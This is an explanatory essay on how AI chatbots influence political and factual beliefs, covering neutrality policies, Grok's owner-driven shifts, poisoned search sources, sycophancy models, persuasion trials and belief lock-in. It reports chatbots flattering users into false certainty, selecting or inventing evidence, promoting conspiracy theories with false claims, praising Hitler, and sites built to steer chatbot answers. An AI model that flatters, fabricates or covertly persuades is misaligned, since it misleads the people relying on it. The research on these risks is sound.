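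Developers also write down how they want a model to treat disputed questions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default and not pursue an agenda of its own. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer opinions about them. Both companies test their models for political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, though most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics.

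Anthropic's method compares a model's help for one side with its help for the other. Amayuelas and colleagues applied it to 12,318 pairs of passages from their 11 models, and the grader marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest scores, with 60–75% of pairs even, and on these topics every model was uneven in the same direction. But the overall score depended heavily on the grader. Three grading models from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs even. A company's headline score for even-handedness therefore depends on the grader as well as the model.

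Even-handedness also depends on which questions the developer treats as having two sides, and the test can't check that decision. If a developer lists addiction as a contested topic, its model will present both the disease account and the habit account. If the developer treats the disease account as settled medicine, the model will give everyone that account and lose no points on the test. This list of contested topics may be the most stable part of a model's worldview, because it applies to all users and none of them can see it.

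Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how far an owner can move these views. *The New York Times* reported in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates. The newspaper also tested successive versions of Grok with 41 political questions. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social questions. xAI's control over Grok was poor in other ways too. That same month, Grok posted praise of Hitler days after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company withdrew the instruction.

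By 2026, outside testing could detect how Grok differed from other chatbots. According to *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the evaluation company Forum AI found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a left-leaning slant, and that only Grok tended to lean right. Grok also had the lowest factual accuracy of the four, at 57.1%, but Claude's was nearly as low at 58.9%, so the comparison doesn't show that changing a model's politics makes it less accurate. The change did not affect everything Grok does. Miyazaki and Thompson found that it relied on *The New York Times* more than on any other news outlet.

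An owner can change a model's politics overnight with a few sentences of instructions, though the effect is uneven and not always what the owner intended. But the model's politics are effectively fixed for users, because winning an argument with Grok doesn't change what it tells the next person.

### What happens when documents disagree with the model

Developers can correct a model's facts by retraining it, and web search can supply newer facts between training runs. For search to work, the model has to prefer the page it retrieves to what it learned in training when the two conflict. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models do this. The researchers gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a document in which they had altered the correct answer. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's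 wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was wildly implausible, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

The models in that experiment are at least two generations old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, the pattern is close to the opposite of a fixed prior, and roughly how a reasonable person treats a reference book. But a model that updates this readily will also update on a false document.

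In September 2026, during the US midterm campaign, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote in *Politico* magazine about an audit of seven chatbots (quoted at length in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). They asked the chatbots about candidates and issues covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, which are partisan sites that pose as independent local newspapers. Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts thought this might simply be because the left-leaning sites post more often.

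These rates don't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its questions from stories the sites had published. Each chatbot answered only 24 questions. NewsGuard also sells reliability ratings for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Most of the answers cited other sources as well, and pink slime sites were the only sources cited in 7.7% of cases.

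A single person can achieve something similar. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election site intended to influence chatbots' answers. Werdmuller (2026) reports in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* that *The Washington Post* found the site cited in 22% of ChatGPT's answers about the election and 75% of Microsoft Copilot's. Claude at first used established voter guides, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

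ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) calls the weakness behind such cases a data void, a topic on which reliable information is scarce. Few outlets write about a county election or something that happened yesterday, so whoever writes first may supply most of what a search finds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that in October a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

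Search engines share this weakness and may be worse. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results did. Companies can also reduce the weakness. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT picked up fake local-news sites that Google's products avoided promoting.

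In all these cases the model adapts to the text it finds, and its readers may then shift toward the views in that text. A site that appears in three-quarters of a chatbot's answers can give the whole audience the same view, even though the model's answers would change as soon as the search results did. The site's owner is then steering the audience through the model.

### How models adjust to the person asking

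A model can also take its view from the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models neutral news items based on 450 policy dilemmas, and added a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Either addition could shift the replies, but a model whose replies shifted easily with the user's opinion did not necessarily respond to the description. Adding both usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

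Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona in the developer's instructions. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the model then moved toward the user's. An owner who shifts a chatbot to the right, as Musk did with Grok, may therefore get one that leans right by default but still moves toward its users' views about as much as before.

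Models seem to conform more than people do. In an earlier experiment, 341 participants rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 open models play those participants. Eleven of the models moved toward the other people's ratings more than the real participants had. These were mostly small models in assigned roles, so the result may not carry over to a commercial assistant.

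More recent models differ widely in this respect. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten copies of a model opposing positions on subsidies for electric cars. When the copies only answered a survey repeatedly, all of them stayed on their assigned side for 20 rounds. When they also read one another's arguments, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash copies remained split into two camps, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 copies ended up on the other side. In a run with more mixed starting positions, most of the spread among the Claude Opus 5 copies disappeared without any discussion. The copies may have been returning to the model's default view, though repeated questioning could also have pushed them all toward the middle.

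### How agreement can lead to a false belief

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed how far a chatbot can go in agreeing with users. In the worst cases, people have come out of long conversations convinced that they had discovered new mathematics or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to a perfectly rational person.

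In their model, vaccines are safe, but a user who wants to know whether they are starts out 50% confident and talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user says either that vaccines are safe or that they aren't, with a probability equal to their current belief in that opinion. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

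Every report then multiplies the odds of one answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report takes an undecided user from 50% to 60%, and a lead of 12 reports on one side takes them past 99%. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never become 99% sure of the falsehood. With one that is always sycophantic, half of them do. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, and even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies caused significantly more false certainty than an impartial one. (They cite an estimate of 50–70% for leading models, as an order of magnitude.)

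Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps only partly, because the chatbot can still choose which true evidence to report. If the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user voices the true opinion, the chance that both pieces support the false one, so that the chatbot has to report one of them, is 16%. A user who believes the falsehood with probability q hears support for it in a share 0.16 + 0.48q of the rounds. Once q passes 71%, this share exceeds one half, and a chatbot that reports only true evidence will, on average, push the user further from the truth.

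Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy and let them estimate from its replies how sycophantic it was. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, it became less common because heavy flattery is easy to notice. Selecting true evidence misled these informed users more than inventing evidence did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

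These results depend on a simplified setting with one question, two possible answers and no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates users of a sycophantic chatbot who also conform to their neighbours. In the simulations, a network of 1,000 people could stay stuck in a false belief until a few well-connected members who had learned the truth led the rest to abandon it.

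### Many views or one

In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot that always flatters amplifies whatever views its users bring but leaves their average belief at 50%, whereas a chatbot that steered users toward its own view would move the average. Flattery and steering also conflict, since a chatbot can't agree with a user who calls addiction a habit while persuading that user it is a disease.

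Real models seem to adapt to some people and steer others. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 say that addiction is a disease, 20 say that it is a habit, and 60 ask which it is. The model agrees with the first 40, which moves the two groups 10 points further apart but leaves their average unchanged. It gives the other 60 its default answer, which moves each of them 10 points toward "disease". The average over all 100 rises by 6 points, entirely because of the 60 who voiced no opinion.

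Sycophancy can then strengthen a belief that the default introduced. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an undecided user talking to a chatbot that always flatters has a 50% chance of becoming 99% sure of one particular answer. If the chatbot's first reply is a default that favours that answer, the user becomes 60% sure of it and is more likely to voice it in the next round and hear it confirmed. The chance of ending up 99% sure then rises to about 74%, or about 90% after a second reply in the same direction. A default that most users meet only once or twice, at the start of a conversation, could therefore determine which belief the flattery strengthens.

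## How far a model moves a single reader

Chandra and colleagues assumed in their model of flattery that one reply raises an undecided user's confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%. Researchers use randomised trials to measure how far real answers move real people. They randomly assign people to talk to a particular model or do something else, such as chat about an unrelated subject, and then compare the two groups' opinions. Because the groups differ only by chance beforehand, a large difference afterwards must come from talking to the model.

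In most of these trials, researchers told the model to change people's minds, which companies don't normally tell their assistants to do. A few trials instead tested models that slanted their help with some other task. One recent trial followed people through eight weeks of nearly ordinary use and found by far the smallest effect.

### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 15.2 points. Conversations had 41–52% more effect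 than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original shift.

The researchers also varied the models' strategy. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted readers' views by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of the extra claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

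Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

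In a companion study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in three national elections. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot supported and measured how each person's views changed. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Science News gives different American figures, with the larger shift among Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention,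 compared with about one in 10 in the other two countries, and a third of the American effect remained after a month.

In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign video. The video raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo group. Conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. They measured opinions immediately afterward, so these figures are upper limits on any lasting change.

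### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A model that can argue for a defensible policy might still fail to persuade people of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again after the conversation. The experiments had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier work with this method had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

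The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models:

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
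| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising people's belief in a theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made hardly any difference, since the standard model complied with requests to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants also found the model more informative and collaborative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. But very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

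The harm was reversed when misled participants had a second conversation, after the final ratings, in which they learned what had happened and saw the model's false claims rebutted. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. But participants got these corrections within minutes, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

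In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to raise belief dropped by roughly two-thirds, while its power to lower belief hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory despite being told to, where belief fell by 14 points. When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction, by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. So the instruction works mainly against invented evidence. It would do little about slanted framing, such as a one-sided account of addiction, because such an account can be slanted without saying anything false.

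GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as though it already had such an instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that behaves this way, but three of the four companies had not done so.

People's willingness to share their views followed a different pattern. Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect: the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by about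 9 points after participants talked to Claude or Grok, which could have been chance. People may hesitate to repeat in public a claim they only half believe, although nobody in the experiment had to publish anything. If so, less of the false belief would reach the text that later models learn from.

### Influence nobody asked for

The trials described so far measure what someone could achieve by using a model to persuade people. They provide less evidence about the effect of a model's default worldview, which reaches people while they are doing something else. A student who asks a model what addiction is, or lets it finish a sentence about addiction, gets one framing with no sign that anyone is arguing for it, and so has little reason to resist. Trials in which people use a slanted model for an ordinary task are therefore more direct evidence of whether models steer their readers.

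The first well-known trial of this kind used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned toward that answer, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and so did their responses to a survey afterwards.

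In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people, summarized in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while a biased autocomplete suggested phrases. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, and that even people who didn't accept the suggestions were affected. Most participants didn't notice the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and warnings before or after the task didn't prevent the shift.

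*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. When an assistant keeps suggesting text, writers evaluate and elaborate on the suggestions instead of searching their memory for ideas. Without suggestions, someone writing about addiction might remember an uncle who gave up drinking when he changed jobs, which fits the view that addiction is a habit. If the assistant has already suggested a sentence about brain disease, the writer may never think of the uncle.

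Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conversations instead of autocomplete. They assigned each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instruction. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services and asked the model for feedback. Democrats with the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who recognized the bias moved about as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

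In the other task, participants used the model to learn about obscure political topics, and four-fifths of them began by asking what the topic was. The slanted versions again shifted opinions, in several cases against the person's own party. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral version also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. This result is the closest to a measurement of how a model's default answers affect opinion, but it is only a hint, because every participant talked to some version of the model, and learning what multifamily housing is might make people favour it whatever the source.

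In the other results, the researchers chose a strong slant. A commercial assistant's default framing is usually weaker, so its effects are probably smaller.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The trial closest to ordinary use is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and a daily news digest, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks, and then 3,160 of them were randomly assigned to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group was instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction,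 and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points, about as much as biased autocomplete did on other issues. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would make a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a difference of 21.

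One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the app, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because adjusting for people who never heard the chatbot's argument just doubles the estimate, to 0.068, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings didn't shift their views more. The mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

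Participants were also more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users through its chatbot would therefore risk losing customers.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift its users' views on a chosen issue with one hidden instruction, but weaker evidence about default framings. The chatbot had to work basic income into conversations about something else, whereas a default framing appears in the answer whenever a user asks about the topic. An earlier side experiment was closer to the second case. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either took a favourable view or gave both sides. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced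 one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a slanted answer to a question the user has raised can shift opinions for weeks, though by less than half as much as an openly persuasive conversation.

### Do more capable models persuade more?

A model can get better at mathematics without getting better at changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, the same conversational training to isolate the effect of size. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation raised persuasion by 1.8 points, or 1.6 points across all their models, including commercial ones. Returns diminish quickly, since each further gain takes ten times as much computation as the last. Among commercial models alone, size made no reliable difference.

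Post-training mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be equal in scale but differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation, gaining that much from scale alone would take about 160 times the computation. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group without the money to train a leading model could therefore build a persuasive one.

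Tailoring arguments to the reader adds little to their persuasiveness. In the British trials, giving the model information about a participant's attitudes and background raised its effect by 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explains much of the difference in persuasiveness between models. Chen and colleagues' results with newer models complicate this explanation. A similar instruction to use facts and evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their transcripts, sources and numbers had no measurable association with opinion change, while suggestions for concrete action,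 such as calling a representative, had a strong one. Those suggestions may not have caused the change, since a model may suggest action mostly to people who are already changing their minds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two experiments modestly support this. Both included Grok 4, so the other models can be compared with it. Claude Sonnet 4 was 3 to 4 points ahead of it in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 points ahead that November. GPT-4.1 was about level with it, and GPT-5 was 4 points ahead. But the margins of error are wide, and only the second experiment always had the model argue against the participant's own view. The newer models in the conspiracy experiments also produced larger shifts than GPT-4o, though they were tested on a separate sample with a slightly different procedure.

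Greater persuasive skill may not help a model much when the subject doesn't come up. In a separate test of single conversations about basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 moved paid survey participants by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 moved them by 0.56. The same two models moved users by 0.034 over eight weeks in the app.

### From one conversation to years of use

The samples may exaggerate the effects. Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they talked about politics because the study asked them to. Both models in that separate test moved Prolific participants further than the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found among voters recruited by e-mail. Few people start political conversations with a model outside studies. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting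 made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%.

People also resist more on matters they care about. The shifts in the American presidential race were less than half as large as those in Canada and Poland. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who were unsure, and Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics on purpose. People can also resist because they distrust the model. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those first told that ChatGPT was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less and argued back more. The warnings about biased autocomplete had no such effect, perhaps because they gave people no partisan reason to resist.

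In an election, a voter who hears one side from a chatbot will soon hear the other from advertisements, friends and news. Most of the trials leave out this competition, but the success of the corrections in the conspiracy experiments suggests that it could undo much of a chatbot's effect. Competition probably protects people less against framings they have no strong feelings about, because nobody buys advertising to defend the alternatives, such as the habit account of addiction.

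The cumulative effect of repeated conversations depends on how the effect of each one fades, which the trials have measured at only one or two points in time. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 4 of them remain a month later. If the effect keeps shrinking by 60% every month, someone who has one such conversation a month will never be more than about 17 points from their original view. If the remaining 4 points are permanent, the same person will be 54 points away after the twelfth conversation. A single follow-up after a month would find 4 points remaining in either case. The permanent gains can't keep adding up at this rate for long, because the scale ends at 100 and people who are already persuaded have less room to move. Velez and colleagues saw no growth across seven weekly surveys, which favours the first pattern, but their participants saw only two or three short mentions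 on average.

Long use might also change how readily people accept what a model tells them. Participants' trust in the app rose slightly during its first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less. People may become more sceptical with experience, or sceptical people may use chatbots more often.

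A ten-year trial could settle some of this, but it would need a comparison group that didn't use such models during that time. Even then, the models could influence that group through friends, teachers and newspapers that used them.

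## How influence adds up across a population

People also influence one another, so the effect of models on a whole society can be larger or smaller than the trials on individual readers suggest.

Small shifts in opinion add up when they go in the same direction, instead of largely canceling out as random shifts do. Suppose that the opinions of 100 million people form a bell curve around the midpoint of a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If everyone moves one point the same way, about 1.6 million people cross from one side of the question to the other, which could decide a close referendum.

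Models now reach enough people for such arithmetic to apply. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, and Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) puts the share of chatbot users two years earlier at 33%. A quarter of adults used chatbots daily, and 42% used them to search for information, more than for any other purpose, according to Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*. Kotran also gives the companies' own counts of users worldwide, which are more than 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT and more than a billion a month for Google's Gemini. (Many people use both, so the two counts can't be added together.)

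Rival models often give similar answers to questions about contested subjects, so they may well shift people's views in the same direction. Adding up these individual shifts leaves out further effects, because readers pass on what they have read and later models learn from what readers write.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out when a feedback loop between one AI and its users would lead to lock-in. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown number, such as the share of people with an addiction who recover without treatment. In every round, each of them makes a new measurement with some random error, much as a person might hear about a few more cases.

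Each participant has a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements. Each also has an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what others report. People hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from everyone. The trust weight λ₁ is how much the AI counts each person's reported evidence, and λ₂ is how much each person counts the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the report at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating ten reported observations as one. The amount of evidence that seems to support each belief then grows as follows:

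person's evidence = own measurements + λ₂ × AI's evidence

AI's evidence = own measurements + λ₁ × (sum of all people's evidence)

Each person mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes what that person reported earlier. Someone who leans toward the disease account might hear it from a chatbot that learned it from people like them, and take this as confirmation. The next version of the chatbot then learns from that same person, who is now more confident.

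To see when this runs out of control, we can follow one unit of the AI's evidence. Each person adds λ₂ units to their own belief. The AI then takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of N − 1 people, so the amount that returns is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The echo fades if the result is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With N = 101, trust weights of 0.09 give 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, while weights of 0.11 give 1.21.

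| Round trips | Echo of one unit, both weights 0.09 | Echo of one unit, both weights 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 6.73 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 45.26 |

New measurements arrive at a constant rate. With weights of 0.09, they eventually outweigh the early errors, and everyone's belief converges on the truth. With weights of 0.11, the old evidence multiplies faster than new evidence comes in. Even after thousands more rounds, measurements from the first 10 rounds make up about 61% of what everyone believes, and those from the first 20 make up 85%. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold of 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero. At exactly 1, beliefs still converge on the truth.

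The theorem as printed is about the private estimates, but this must be a mistake. A private estimate is an average of independent measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the paper's appendix tracks the error in the aggregate beliefs, and the result makes sense only for those. So in this model, people who have locked in a false belief still have the evidence to correct it, and would correct it if they relied only on their own observations.

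"False" here means only that the belief doesn't settle exactly on the true value. With weights of 0.11, the model's equations give a typical final error of 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the early rounds combine independent observations from 101 sources. The greater danger is that the population stops responding to evidence. If the early observations share a bias, perhaps because everyone learned from the same textbook, the population will keep it. If the recovery rate later changes, hardly anyone's belief will change with it.

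### How realistic the threshold is

The result's most important assumption is that trust stays the same as the number of users grows. If it did, a chatbot with a billion users would cause lock-in even with trust weights of 0.0001, which is hard to believe. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues accept that people trust less as groups get larger, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. An AI might likewise average its users' views, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1). Then (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ reduces to λ₂, so lock-in requires people to count the AI's evidence at more than face value.

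People may also discount chatbots' answers because they know that chatbots learn from human writing. Qiu and colleagues think that users tend to see models as objective third parties, and that developers make a similar mistake when they treat users' preferences as unaffected by the model. Both seem plausible, but experiments are needed to measure how much people double-count in practice.

The model also leaves out conversation between people. Adding it would make lock-in easier, because people would also double-count one another's beliefs. For example, at trust weights of 0.09, the population crosses the threshold once the weights each person gives the 99 others total more than 0.19. But real conversation can also reduce double counting, such as when two friends discover they got the same statistic from the same chatbot.

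Speed matters too, because each round trip includes an update of the AI. If an update takes a year, an echo that grows by 21% per round trip needs about a decade to grow sevenfold. In that time, fact-checkers would be at work, and models might learn things without relying on people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues mention both as forces against lock-in but leave open how strong they are.

### Simulated people agree too easily

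Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each of 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted the authority and then restated their views. The four topics were whether public discourse has become more stupid since 2016, whether population decline will help the young, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was a disaster for American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring.

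A larger model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up close together near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started on both sides, averaging near 0.5, and finished around 0.9.

The instructions probably caused some of this. They described the authority as an expert. They also told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, so anyone with a mixed view had to choose a side. A belief is locked in only if the group resists new evidence, and the runs introduced none, so they can't show whether the group would have done so.

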